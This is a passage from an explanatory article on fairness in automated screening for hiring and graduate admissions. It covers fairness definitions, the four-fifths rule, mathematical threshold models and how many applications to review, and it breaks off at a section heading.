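# Fairness in automated screening for graduate admissions and hiring

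## How large applicant pools are screened and how fairness is measured

Automated screening uses software to score, rank or filter applications before a person reads them. Large employers use it to choose whom to interview, and some universities use it to choose which applicants an admissions committee will consider closely. The software ranges from a rule that removes anyone without a given degree to a statistical model fitted to thousands of earlier applications. Employers and universities use it mostly because a hiring manager or faculty committee does not have time to read several thousand applications.

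Economics, computer science, statistics and employment law all study the fairness of this screening, but they do not share one definition of fairness. Two issues recur in this research. First, a large pool lets the selector set a high threshold (the score an applicant must reach to pass a stage), which can change both the quality of the people selected and the differences between groups. Second, software that narrows the pool reduces the number of files that get a full review (a complete human reading), so a strong applicant with a low score may never have a human reader.

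### From application to offer

Selection runs in roughly the same order everywhere. Software scores each application, and the selector forms a shortlist by setting a threshold or working down a ranking. Human reviewers then read the shortlisted files in full, interview some of the applicants and make offers. A bigger applicant pool produces a longer shortlist if the threshold is fixed. If the selector instead works down a ranking to fill a fixed number of interview places, the shortlist stays the same length and the score needed to reach it rises.

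Large firms use software from the start of screening. *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 report by Fuller, Raman and colleagues from Harvard Business School and the consulting firm Accenture, describes a common arrangement. The employer enters requirements such as a bachelor's degree or a licence, and the system removes applicants who lack them and ranks the rest by attributes such as years of experience or the presence of key words. Some filters exclude applicants who have an unwanted attribute. Among employers who screened middle-skill applicants this way, 48% filtered on gaps of more than six months in a work history, regardless of the cause. Such a filter is harsher than a score because strengths elsewhere in the file cannot make up for the failed criterion. After screening, companies typically interviewed four to six people.

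A PhD programme judges more varied material, including transcripts, a statement of purpose, letters from referees and perhaps publications. Software may check minimum marks, and a department may add a model that sorts files by how much reading they need, as the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin did with a system called GRADE. Faculty still make the offers. Medical schools use a similar arrangement on a larger scale. Software at the Zucker School of Medicine in New York sorts about 5,000 applications a year into "yes", "no" and "further review", according to *AI will now read your medical school application*, an undated article in the Association of American Medical Colleges' AAMCNews. The committee then reviews 1,500 to 2,000 of the applications and offers about 800 interviews.

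Admissions officers stress that screening software makes recommendations and that people still make the decisions. That distinction weakens as applicant pools grow. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) treats a "do not recommend" from the software as equivalent to a rejection in high-volume hiring, because nobody has time to read those applicants' files. Admissions staff may well check that the software applied the school's criteria correctly, but that takes much less work than reading the file.

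### How large the pools are

Published averages for the number of applicants per job vary widely. Fuller and colleagues give almost 120 applicants per posting in the early 2010s and 250 per corporate job by the end of that decade. The trade publication HR Dive, citing the recruiting-software firm Employ, reports an average of 207.2 applications per job in 2024 and 257.6 in 2025, a rise of 24%. The positions that Bommasani and colleagues studied, mostly at very large companies between 2018 and 2022, averaged 2,404 applications. ICIMS, another recruiting-software firm, counted 31 applicants per open role in spring 2026, and its application volume had fallen by 10% while openings rose. Each firm uses data from its own customers, so trends within one series are more informative than comparisons between series.

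PhD programmes generally receive fewer applications than the largest employers. A department typically receives a few hundred a year, though the best-known computer science programmes may receive thousands. Medical schools with pools in the thousands spend many hours on screening. George Washington University's medical school receives 13,000 applications, and AAMCNews reports that each member of its review team spends 20 to 25% of their working time from July to February reviewing about 2,500 of them. At New York University's medical school, manual screening took more than 6,000 hours of faculty time a year.

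AI-written applications are probably making applicant pools bigger, though most of the evidence is circumstantial. Burleigh (2026), in *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*, reports the chief executive's 30% figure as an increase over the years before the pandemic. The article also reports that users of the job-search platform Simplify sent an average of 45 applications a month in May 2025, up from 22 in 2024. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that companies now receive nearly three times as many applications for entry-level jobs as in 2022. It attributes this to easier applying and fewer jobs, and a weak labour market would enlarge the pools even without AI. Pools can also grow without any increase in the number of job seekers, since every pool doubles if everyone applies to twice as many jobs.

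The strongest causal evidence on AI writing concerns its effect on how well cover letters distinguish between applicants. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short-term remote work, which gave subscribers on certain plans a one-click tool for writing cover letters in April 2023. Their data cover 5.8 million bids on 114,244 jobs, or about 51 bids per job. Before the launch, letters that closely matched the job description were associated with more callbacks. Afterwards that correlation fell by 52%, both for letters written with the tool and for those written without it, and employers gave more weight to workers' reputation scores from past jobs. Because the site caps how many bids a worker may submit each month, the study is poorly suited to measuring growth in applicant pools. It does show a screening problem in addition to volume,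 since the text of an application now distinguishes less well between applicants, and the obvious substitute, a track record, favours people who already have one.

These figures are all for job applications. AI drafting may have a smaller effect on PhD applicant pools, because a PhD application still requires transcripts, reference letters and usually a fee.

### The claim that 90% of employers use these tools

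The common claim that 90% of employers screen applicants with algorithms is broader than the original survey supports. Bommasani and colleagues put the figure at "over 90%" of US employers, citing Fuller and colleagues, and the Stanford HAI article says 90% of US employers use "AI screening tools".

In January and February 2020, the survey covered 2,275 executives at firms with at least 50 employees, divided evenly among the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. Of the executives, 63% said their firm used a recruitment management system, a broad category of software that can advertise openings, find and score candidates, and schedule interviews. The American share was 75%. Fuller and colleagues report that 94% of employers used "their" system to filter or rank applicants for middle-skill jobs at the first stage, and 92% did so for high-skill jobs. A firm without a system cannot filter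 with it, so these must be percentages of the firms that had one. On that reading, about 59% of all the employers surveyed used software to screen middle-skill applicants, as did about 70% of the American employers if those with a system filtered at the average rate.

Software that filters or ranks applicants does not necessarily use AI. Executives whose firms filtered or ranked in this way were given a list of criteria, from academic performance to criminal record, and marked those that their system used. A rule that drops every résumé without a degree counts as filtering. Screening by software of some kind is normal in big firms, but the survey does not support the claim that nine in ten American employers screen with AI. In December 2025, SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, asked 1,908 HR professionals directly about AI for a later survey, *The State of AI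 in HR 2026*. It found that 39% of organisations used AI in HR, rising to 60% of the largest, and that 27% used it in recruiting, including for tasks such as scheduling interviews and placing job advertisements. Burleigh cites a consulting company's much higher figure, that 99% of hiring managers use AI somewhere in hiring.

### What a score predicts

The builders of a scoring model must choose a target, the recorded outcome that the model will predict from an application. Past decisions are the easiest target to obtain because every admissions office and HR department keeps them. New York University's medical school trained its tool on more than 14,000 applications from 2013 to 2017 and the human screeners' decisions on them, then compared the tool's recommendations with human ones in a later year. A test like this measures success by agreement with the committee. If the committee had undervalued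 applicants from little-known colleges, a model that accurately reproduced its decisions would undervalue them too, and the measured agreement would still be high.

Success at interview is a somewhat more informative target. Interviewers have met the applicant and may have tested a skill, so they know things that aren't in the file. Their judgement can still reflect their prejudices, and it exists only for applicants someone chose to interview.

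Later performance, such as grades, completion of the doctorate, sales, a supervisor's rating or years in the post, is closest to what the selector wants to know, but it is slow and hard to measure. A doctorate takes many years, so a model trained on completed ones reflects applicants from most of a decade ago. An admissions dean at George Washington told AAMCNews that they hope AI will one day identify applicants likely to succeed academically, but the tools now in use are some way from doing that. Employers sometimes substitute a quicker measure. The vendor pymetrics, for example, trained each of its models to separate at least 50 current employees in a role from random profiles in its database. Such a model predicts how closely applicants resemble people who hold the job, which predicts good work only if the employer picks its good workers as the examples.

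Interview results and later performance are known only for the people who were selected, a problem researchers call selective labels. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants, a screen passes 200, of whom 120 turn out to be qualified. The selector can calculate that 60% of the shortlist was qualified, but not what share of all qualified applicants the screen found, because the records don't show how many of the 800 rejected applicants were qualified. If 80 of them were, the screen found 120 of 200 qualified applicants, or 60%. If 400 were, it found 120 of 520, or 23%.

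The missing outcomes also distort training. Suppose a committee admits people with low marks only when their letters are exceptional. Those admitted with low marks will then tend to do well, and a model trained on the marks but not the letters will score everyone with low marks too high. To correct this, the selector has to learn about people below the threshold, for instance by deliberately interviewing some low scorers, because more records of the same kind do not help. Training on past decisions has other faults but avoids this problem, since the committee decided about everyone.

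### Three definitions of fairness

Selection rates are equal when the same share of each group passes. Equal opportunity means that equally qualified applicants have the same chance of selection whatever their group. If applicants are simply either qualified or not, this means that the same share of each group's qualified members passes. Calibration is a property of the score, and means that the predicted probabilities match actual rates within each group. For example, among applicants in each group who are given a 30% probability of being qualified, about 30% are qualified.

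Each fairness measure sounds reasonable, but they can conflict when groups differ in their share of qualified applicants. Imagine two groups of 100 people and software that gives each person either an 80% or a 20% probability of being qualified. In group A, 50 people get the high score and 40 of them are qualified, as are 10 of the 50 with the low score, for a total of 50. In group B, 25 people get the high score and 20 of them are qualified, as are 15 of the 75 with the low score, for a total of 35. The score is perfectly calibrated in both groups. The table shows the results of three selection rules. Where a rule selects low scorers from group B, it picks them at random, and the table shows the expected count.

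| Selection rule | Passing from A | Passing from B | Qualified people passing, A | Qualified people passing, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scores only | 50 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 40 of 50 (80%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Equal selection rates | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 40 of 50 (80%) | 25 of 35 (71%) |
| Equal opportunity | 50 of 100 | 65 of 100 | 40 of 50 (80%) | 28 of 35 (80%) |

Selecting only the high scorers fails both of the other tests, even though a score of 80% means the same thing in both groups. Qualified members of group B are more often low scorers (15 of 35, against 10 of 50 in group A), so a single threshold rejects a larger share of them. Equalising the selection rates closes part of that gap. Closing all of it requires selecting 40 low scorers from group B, which raises B's selection rate above A's. The score remains calibrated throughout, because calibration does not depend on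 how the score is used. Under the lower two rules, however, the groups no longer share a threshold, and some people with a 20% score are selected from group B but none from group A.

More accurate prediction would remove some of the conflict. If software could identify every qualified applicant, passing exactly those people would satisfy equal opportunity, but the selection rates would still be 50% and 35%. Much of the disagreement about which definition to prefer is about whether to believe those two numbers. People who trust the measure of qualification will see little wrong with unequal selection rates, while those who think it reflects a past committee's prejudices, as it may when the software is trained to predict past decisions, have a reason to want the rates closer together. Selective labels also make equal opportunity hard to check, because doing so requires knowing how many qualified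 people the screen rejected.

### The four-fifths rule and its test

Selection rates need no such knowledge. An employer can calculate them from two counts per group, and US employment guidelines start there. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Under the four-fifths rule a ratio below 0.8 is large enough to matter in practice. As Bommasani and colleagues apply the guidelines, adverse impact also requires statistical significance, which they check with a two-proportion test. Write s₁ and n₁ for the selection rate and number of applicants in the most selected group, s₂ and n₂ for the group of interest, and p for the selection rate of the two groups together. The test statistic is then

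z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

The denominator is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce if both groups had the same underlying rate. A z of 1.96 or more counts as significant because chance would produce a gap that large, in either direction, only about 5% of the time.

Suppose 300 people from group A apply and 150 pass, while 100 from group B apply and 30 pass. The pass rates are 50% and 30%, so the impact ratio is 0.6, well under four-fifths. In total, 180 of 400 applicants passed, so the pooled pass rate p is 0.45. The denominator of z is 0.057, so z is 0.20 / 0.057, or about 3.5. This is adverse impact, which can prompt an investigation but does not by itself make the employer's conduct illegal. Disparate-impact law, which governs practices that are neutral on their face but fall harder on one group, has further steps.

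If the pool is a tenth of the size, with 15 of 30 applicants passing from group A and 3 of 10 from group B, the rates and their ratio stay the same, but z drops to 1.1 and the difference is no longer significant. One more success in group B would raise its rate to 40% and the ratio to 0.8, enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule. With these rates and this mix of groups, the gap becomes significant only when there are about 127 applicants. A small employer can therefore select one group at 60% of another's rate year after year without any single round showing adverse impact, so the lack of such a finding is weak evidence of equal treatment. In very large pools, even trivial differences can be significant. With 30,000 applicants from group A and 10,000 from group B, rates of 50% and 48% give a z of about 3.5, but the ratio is 0.96, so the four-fifths condition prevents the difference from being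 counted as adverse impact.

A high threshold weakens the test, just as a small pool does. If a selective PhD programme passed only 5% of group A and 3% of group B from the same 400 applicants, 15 people from group A and 3 from group B would pass. The impact ratio would still be 0.6, but z would be 0.84, and the programme would need about 2,200 applicants for the same ratio to be statistically significant. It could pool several years of admissions to reach that number, but different committees may have applied different standards in different years.

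## Mathematical models of high admission and hiring thresholds

A selector with a large pool of applicants can fill every place with people whose scores are far above average. Mathematical models of this situation derive their conclusions from assumptions about how quality varies among applicants, what errors the score contains and how the selector uses it. Several of the models below reach contradictory conclusions, mostly because they assume different kinds of error in the score.

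### What a large pool makes possible

If scores follow a normal distribution, 2.3% of applicants score at least two standard deviations above the mean. Filling 100 places with such people would take about 4,400 applicants. The positions in the Bommasani study averaged 2,404 applications, so about 55 applicants per position would score above that threshold. A PhD programme with 300 applicants would have about seven.

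Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, compares two ways of filling 10 places from 100 candidates, a threshold set in advance and a ranking, when the average quality of the pool shifts without the selector noticing. Taking the top ten secured 96% of the quality that a selector with perfect knowledge would have obtained, regardless of the shift. The threshold secured between 64% and 85%, mostly because it left places unfilled. However, ranking fills every place even when the pool is too weak to justify it.

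The arithmetic also assumes that the extra applicants resemble the earlier ones and would accept an offer. If a pool has doubled because everyone now applies to twice as many jobs, the top scorers are in several pools, and many will take jobs elsewhere.

### What happens to quality and to group differences

The rest of this section uses one example. The score equals true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed, and its correlation with quality is 0.5. Group B's mean score is 0.3 standard deviations below group A's, and the same threshold applies to everyone. The table shows the results as the threshold rises, with quality measured in standard deviations above group A's mean.

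| Selection rate, group A | Threshold, in standard deviations above A's mean score | Average quality of those selected from A | Selection rate, group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.40 | 38% | 0.76 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.88 | 5.7% | 0.57 |
| 2.3% | 2.00 | 1.19 | 1.1% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 1.33 | 0.43% | 0.43 |

The quality column comes from a standard formula, which Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, give in a more general form:

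average quality of those selected = r × φ(z) / p

Here r is the correlation between score and quality, z is the threshold, φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z, and p is the share of applicants above it. The fraction φ(z)/p is the average score of the people who pass, in standard deviations above the mean. At a 1% selection rate it is 0.0267/0.01, or 2.67. Multiplying by r gives their average quality, which is lower because people with very high scores have usually been lucky as well as good. With a correlation of 0.5, someone who scores 2.67 is on average only 1.33 standard deviations above the mean in quality.

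The impact ratio compares two tails of the normal curve:

impact ratio = [1 − Φ(z + d)] / [1 − Φ(z)]

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, and d is the gap between the groups' mean scores, here 0.3 standard deviations. Both groups face the same threshold, but it is 0.3 further above group B's mean than group A's. When the threshold is near the middle of the curve, the impact ratio (group B's pass rate divided by group A's) is just under four-fifths. Raising the threshold far into the upper tail reduces the ratio to well under a half, even though d is unchanged, because the same 0.3 difference removes a larger proportion of passes there.

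The quality of those selected rises more slowly as the applicant pool grows. Lowering the selection rate from 10% to 1% takes ten times as many applicants per place and adds 0.45 standard deviations of quality. Lowering it from 50% to 10% adds about as much but takes only five times as many applicants.

Two equally accurate screens would also agree less about whom to pick as the threshold rises. Suppose two selectors use scores that each correlate 0.5 with quality but have independent errors, so that the scores correlate 0.25 with each other. At a 50% selection rate, 58% of the people one selector picks are also picked by the other. The overlap falls to 19% at a 10% rate and 4% at a 1% rate. The closest real test comes from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that twice sent the same submissions to two separate committees. Arbuzov reports that about half of the papers one committee accepted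 were not accepted by the other. A model of this kind predicts that figure well, although it takes the correlation between the committees from the same data.

The calculation assumes that scores follow a normal curve and that the correlation is as strong at the top as in the whole pool. Both assumptions are hard to check at high thresholds. Many real scores have a ceiling, so hundreds of applicants may be tied with perfect marks where a normal curve would have separated them. The correlation may also be weaker at the top, but because of selective labels, a selector who has only ever admitted the top 1% has little data to test this.

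### A college followed by an employer

A low impact ratio does not by itself show whether equally good applicants had equal chances. Kannan, Roth and Ziani (2018), in *Downstream Effects of Affirmative Action*, study that question with a two-stage model. A college admits students by an exam, and an employer then decides which graduates to hire. True quality is distributed differently in each group, and the college does not change it. The exam score is quality plus a normally distributed error. The employer knows each group's distribution and the college's rules, and hires graduates whose expected quality exceeds the cost of hiring them.

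Kannan and colleagues have two goals for this system. The first is equal opportunity from end to end, meaning that a student's chance of being both admitted and hired depends on their quality and not on their group. The second is that the employer has no reason to look at group membership.

A single admission threshold normally achieves neither. Suppose that the 0.3 gap in the running example reflects a real difference. With a correlation of 0.5, scores are twice as spread out as quality, so the gap in average quality is 0.6 standard deviations. At a threshold that admits 10% of group A, the average quality of graduates is 0.88 for group A and 0.40 for group B. An employer who breaks even on a graduate of quality 0.6 and knows nothing else about individuals will hire every graduate from A and none from B, not even a brilliant one.

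If the college raises the threshold until it admits only 1% of group A, the average quality of graduates is 1.33 in group A and 0.87 in group B. Both averages are above 0.6, so the employer hires every graduate and gains nothing from knowing which group they belong to. Hiring then depends only on admission, and because the exam's errors are the same for both groups, two students of equal quality have the same chance of being admitted. In this example, the employer starts hiring every graduate when group A's admission rate falls to about 4%. Kannan and colleagues prove that with normal distributions, a high enough threshold always leads the employer to hire every graduate, for any range of hiring costs, because the average quality of those admitted rises without limit in both groups.

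The impact ratio at that 1% threshold is still 0.43. Equal opportunity holds because it compares people of the same quality, and in this example group B has fewer people of high quality. Kannan and colleagues acknowledge that a system could meet both of their goals while employing very few people from one group.

A student two standard deviations above the mean in quality has the same chance of passing the 1% threshold whichever group they come from, but that chance is only about 6% because the exam is a weak measure of quality. The employer is satisfied with the graduates and never meets the 94% of such students who don't pass.

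The result depends heavily on the exam's errors. Kannan and colleagues set the variance of these errors to one, which only fixes the unit of measurement, but they also assume that the errors are equally large in both groups and favour neither, which does matter. If the exam understated the quality of group B, equally good students would no longer have equal chances of admission. If the exam had no error, the college could set its threshold at the employer's break-even point, and every graduate would be worth hiring.

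The college must also withhold grades. If the employer sees them, it interprets each grade using the group's average, so it expects a group B graduate with a middling grade to be of lower quality than a group A graduate with the same grade. For a single known hiring cost, the college can correct this by setting a different admission threshold for each group so that the employer requires the same grade from both. Kannan and colleagues prove that when hiring costs vary, no pair of thresholds achieves either goal unless the college admits nobody.

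The positive result therefore applies in few cases. Colleges that need to fill many places cannot set the threshold high enough, and Kannan and colleagues note that only the very top business schools seem to withhold grades. Employers also interview graduates and read references, and in the model any further information about an individual has the same effect as a grade.

### Scores that are noisier for one group

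An admissions committee may know how to read a transcript from a familiar university but have little idea how to read one from elsewhere. Its scores for applicants from unfamiliar universities will then contain larger errors, even if they are right on average. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) shows that a selector who ignores this difference will pick too many people from the group with the larger errors whenever fewer than half of all applicants pass. Larger errors produce more undeservedly high scores as well as more undeservedly low ones, but only the high scores pass a high threshold.

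In *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*, Garg, Li and Monachou (2020) reach the opposite conclusion about which group loses. In their model, the selector knows how noisy each group's information is and estimates each applicant's quality accordingly. A high score from a noisy source raises the estimate only a little above average. Few people from the group with noisier information get an estimate high enough for a selective programme, so that group is underrepresented.

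A variant of the running example shows both results. Two groups of equal size have the same distribution of quality, but scores correlate 0.5 with quality in group A and only 0.4 in group B. The number of places is the same under each rule.

| Selection rule | Selection rate, A | Selection rate, B (noisier) | Average quality of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw scores | 1.0% | 3.1% | 1.00 |
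| Equal selection rates | 2.1% | 2.1% | 1.08 |
| Highest expected quality | 3.1% | 1.0% | 1.11 |

The groups are equally good, but the impact ratio is 0.32 under both the first rule and the last, which disadvantage different groups. Requiring equal selection rates yields better selections than using raw scores because it removes some of the lucky high scorers from group B. Emelianov and colleagues prove that this gain occurs at every selection rate except 50%, where the two rules coincide. If the selector already allows for the noise, however, the same requirement slightly lowers quality.

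Screening software that adds up points and ranks applicants by their totals is close to the first rule. A model fitted to outcomes, with information about how reliable each source is, is closer to the last rule. The direction of the unfairness therefore depends on a design choice that applicants are unlikely to know about.

Emelianov and colleagues also tried their rule on 384,977 results from the 2009 entrance exam for India's technology institutes. This tests the rule when quality is not normally distributed and its distribution differs between men and women. They treated the actual marks as true quality and added artificial errors, larger for women than for men, so the results are not evidence that real scores are noisier for women. When women's scores were very noisy and places were few, equal selection rates raised the average quality of those selected by up to about 30%. When the errors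 were similar in size for both groups, the same rule lowered average quality by about 2%, because more men than women had high marks.

If noise is the problem, better information, such as a standardised test score, is an obvious remedy. Suppose group B's applicants could add a test whose score alone has a correlation of 0.58 with quality in both groups. For the selector who uses expected quality, the impact ratio in the example would rise from 0.32 to 0.77. Dropping such a test would hurt group B, even though the test is no more accurate for B than for A.

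Unequal access to the test can reverse that result, because a test requirement excludes people who cannot take the test, however able they are. Garg and colleagues prove that dropping the test raises the disadvantaged group's share of admissions only when that group's access is below some level. In the example, where everyone in group A can take the test, dropping it raises group B's share only if fewer than about 40% of group B can take it. They cite one estimate that for every ten poor American students who score as ready for college, another five would score that well but never take the exam. They also report that after the University of California, Berkeley dropped the GRE, a graduate entrance test, applications to its graduate programmes rose by 19% and those from underrepresented minority doctoral applicants by 42%. The comparison spans the pandemic, which may also have affected applications,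 and it does not show how well the programmes chose among the applicants.

In simulations based on data from the University of Texas at Austin, Garg and colleagues found realistic cases in which dropping a test improved both academic quality and fairness, and others in which it worsened both. To tell which case applied, a programme would need to know what access its applicants have to the test and how informative its other material is for each group.

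### Scores that are biased against one group

Noise can push a score either way, while bias consistently pushes one group's scores down. If the groups in the original example are equally good and the 0.3 gap in their mean scores is entirely bias, the selection rates and impact ratios stay the same, but the quality of the people selected changes.

A person from group B who just reaches the threshold would have scored 0.3 higher without the bias. With a correlation of 0.5, they are on average 0.15 standard deviations better than a person from group A with the same score. Arbuzov connects this with the outcome test, associated with the economist Gary Becker. Under this test, if the people admitted from one group later outperform the rest, the selector probably held that group to a higher standard.

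The test can easily give the wrong result. If the 0.3 gap were entirely real, people from group B at the threshold would perform 0.45 standard deviations worse than those from group A. If three-quarters of the gap were bias and one quarter real, the two effects would cancel, and people at the threshold would perform equally well in both groups. An employer using the test would then find no bias, even though the score substantially undervalued group B. Arbuzov gives the general formula and also warns that a gap in performance alone does not identify a bias.

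Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, ask whether the Rooney Rule can improve the quality of finalists when a committee cannot correct its own bias. The rule, named after a policy that the US National Football League adopted in 2002, requires at least one finalist for a job to come from an underrepresented group. In their model, the committee judges majority candidates correctly but divides every minority candidate's potential by a bias factor. Potential follows the same power law in both groups, so a few people have far more of it than the rest, as with citations or book sales.

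In the extreme case, a committee choosing two finalists ranks every majority candidate above every minority candidate. The Rooney Rule makes it replace the second-best majority candidate with the best minority candidate. Let the probability that someone's potential exceeds t be t^−(1+δ), where a smaller δ means more extreme differences between people, and let the minority group be α times the size of the majority. In a large pool, the expected potential of the second-best majority candidate is δ/(1+δ) times that of the best majority candidate, and the expected potential of the best minority candidate is α^(1/(1+δ)) times that of the best majority candidate. When δ = 1, these ratios are 1/2 and √α, so the rule raises the expected quality of the finalists whenever the minority group is more than a quarter of the size of the majority.

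With a finite bias the condition is stricter. Kleinberg and Raghavan's formula implies that, for δ = 1 and groups of equal size, the rule improves the selection on average only if the committee undervalues minority candidates by a factor of at least about 1.85. If the minority group is half the size of the majority, the factor must be at least about 2.9. Below those levels, a committee that leaves out every minority candidate is right often enough that overruling it makes the selection worse on average.

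The formula for this condition is accurate to about 1% with 50 majority applicants, and enlarging the pool further does not change whether the rule helps. Pool size does matter when quality has a maximum, as when it is measured as a percentile. For two finalists and groups of equal size, Kleinberg and Raghavan show that the rule then helps in any sufficiently large pool, however mild the bias, as long as the bias causes even the best minority candidates to be rated below the maximum. This is because a large pool will almost always include a majority candidate close enough to the maximum to displace them.

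The result depends heavily on the assumption that both groups have the same distribution of potential, which guarantees that a rejected minority group contains strong candidates. Critics of the rule dispute this assumption for particular jobs. The model also leaves out random error in the committee's judgements. It ends at the choice of finalists, so it doesn't cover the case where a biased committee interviews the required candidate and then rejects them. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (2020) considers repeated decisions, in which a panel may become less biased as it sees how good the candidates it would have overlooked are. It also covers a version with several reserved places, after the football league broadened its rule in 2020 to require two minority candidates for head-coaching jobs.

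### When equal opportunity allows a whole group to be rejected

Some selectors fill a place with the first applicant who reaches the threshold, as in rolling admissions. *Fair Sequential Selection Using Supervised Learning Models* (Khalili, Zhang and Abroshan, 2021) models this with an endless sequence of applicants. The selector wants to maximise the chance that the person chosen is qualified and loses nothing by waiting, so the best threshold is as high as possible.

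They then require approximate equal opportunity, meaning that qualified applicants' chances of passing may differ between groups by no more than a small tolerance, such as one percentage point. They prove that the best policy can be to accept only people with the maximum score from one group and nobody from the other. This happens when raising either threshold always improves accuracy and, in each group, the share of qualified people who have the maximum score is no larger than the tolerance.

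If only 0.8% of group A's qualified applicants reach the top score, their chance of passing is 0.8%, while group B's is zero. The difference is under one percentage point, so the policy counts as fair. A tolerance that would be strict at a 50% selection rate permits total exclusion at a 1% rate. Exact equal opportunity would forbid this policy, and so would a limit on the ratio of the two chances, which is zero here. The finding is a strong argument against measuring fairness by absolute differences when thresholds are high, but a much weaker one against equal opportunity itself.

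Khalili and colleagues use American credit scores to illustrate the problem, treating people who did not default as qualified. Their pool was 88% White and 12% Black. With a one-point tolerance, the best policy filled the place with a qualified White applicant 99% of the time and with a qualified Black applicant essentially never. Both groups faced the same threshold of 99.5 out of 100, which almost no Black applicants reached. When the policy also had to give the place at least an even chance of being filled within 100 applicants, it selected a qualified Black applicant 4% of the time.

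Their alternative, Equal Selection, requires the place to be equally likely to go to a qualified member of each group. With thresholds of 98 for White applicants and 65 for Black applicants, it brought both probabilities to about 48% and reduced accuracy only from 99% to 97%. Because the rule ignores group size, a qualified person from the small group has a far better chance than one from the large group. An institution might want this for diversity, but it would have to give up the principle that equally qualified individuals should have equal chances.

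### When applicants respond to the threshold

Most of these models treat the applicant pool as fixed, but a high threshold can change who applies. Hancart (2026), in *Selection Procedures in Competitive Admission*, models two firms that each choose a test, after which every candidate applies to the firm that offers the better chance. When places are scarce and the firms behave alike, both choose the most difficult test available. A firm that switched to an easier test would attract the weaker candidates, because strong candidates would rather take a hard test that few people pass than compete for places with everyone who passes an easy one. Candidates divide evenly between two identical firms, so each firm still draws a cross-section of the population. Hancart also finds that, under some conditions, one firm becomes selective and attracts only strong candidates, while weaker ones go to the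 other. The selective firm would then need fewer applications per place than in the running example. Each candidate in the model can apply only once, which fits a time-consuming PhD application better than a job market in which people send dozens of applications a month.

The selection rule can also affect whether applicants become qualified. *Comparing Fairness Criteria Based on Social Outcome* (Komiyama and Shimao, 2018) models applicants who make the effort to become qualified only if it sufficiently improves their chance of acceptance. One group can have less incentive to make that effort under either a single threshold for everyone or equal selection rates. Of the rules compared, only equalised odds removes this difference. It extends equal opportunity by also giving unqualified people the same chance of acceptance in each group. In the paper's data, it also produced the lowest total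 benefit to applicants and firms combined.

Over several generations, selection for scarce places can create the differences in qualifications that later selectors observe. Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, model two initially identical groups and a college that measures qualifications perfectly, treats both groups alike and always admits the best-qualified students. Attending makes the next generation more likely to be well qualified. Chance alone repeatedly puts one group ahead, especially in small populations. These gaps eventually close, but more slowly the more a place at the college is worth. If the leading group gains even a slight extra advantage from being ahead, such as better contacts, the gap becomes permanent.

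## Mathematical models of how many applications to review

A selector who cannot read every file has to decide how many to read, and which. Each full review takes time, but any unread file may belong to a qualified applicant. The models below quantify that trade-off. They also show that the qualified applicants who are missed are not a random sample, because the score may be less informative about some applicants, reviewers may stop before the end of the pile, and a manager may choose unevenly from a balanced shortlist.

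### What each extra review finds

Suppose a programme receives 1,000 applications and a calibrated score gives 100 applicants a 0.6 chance of being qualified, 200 a 0.3 chance and 700 a 0.05 chance. The pool should then contain about 60 + 60 + 35 = 155 qualified people. The table assumes that reviewers work down the ranking, spend 15 minutes on each file and always recognise a qualified applicant.

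| Files read | Qualified people in the latest 100 files | Total found | Missed, out of 155 | Reviewing time per qualified person in the latest 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 60 | 95 | 25 minutes |
| 200 | 30 | 90 | 65 | 50 minutes |
| 300 | 30 | 120 | 35 | 50 minutes |
| 400 | 5 | 125 | 30 | 5 hours |
| 1,000 | 5 | 155 | 0 | 5 hours |

A programme willing to spend two hours of faculty time to find one more qualified applicant should stop at 300 files, which means missing about 35 qualified applicants. A programme with only 20 places may not mind, since it already has 120 qualified applicants to choose from. The missed applicants have more reason to object, and the selector needs them less as the pool grows.

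The programme will not see these misses in its own records because of selective labels. It could check for them by reading 100 of the 700 low-scoring files, chosen at random, which would take 25 hours. If the score is right, about five of those applicants would be qualified. Finding 15 would show that the score badly undervalues the applicants at the bottom.

*Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (2026) argues that early screening should be judged mainly by recall, the share of qualified applications that it keeps. A weak proposal that gets through takes a reviewer some time, but a good one that the software removes is never reconsidered. In the example, recall is 77% when reviewers read 300 files. But recall alone is not enough to decide how many files to read, because reading everything always maximises it.

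Small changes in a threshold can have large effects on recall. In a simulation of résumé matching, *The Algorithmic Barrier* (2026) raised the similarity score that a résumé needed for selection from 0.30 to 0.70. Recall fell from 1.00 to 0.11, while the share of selected candidates who were qualified rose from 0.50 to 0.96. Keyword matching found 52% of the qualified candidates. A method that compares meaning found 90%, though more of the people it selected were unqualified. The simulation deliberately varied the wording of résumés, which puts keyword matching at a disadvantage.

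Some software both accepts and rejects applicants, like the medical school system in New York that sorts files into "yes", "no" and "further review". For such systems, *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) shows that a fixed number of reviews prevents the most errors when people read the files with scores closest to 0.5. Software that accepts everyone with a score of 0.9 is wrong about one in ten of them, but at 0.5 it is wrong half the time whether it accepts or rejects them. This result assumes that the two kinds of error are equally bad. If missing a qualified applicant is nine times as bad as interviewing an unqualified one, the files most worth reading are those with scores near 0.1, which a selector starting with the highest scores might never reach.

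### Who is missed when the score is less informative

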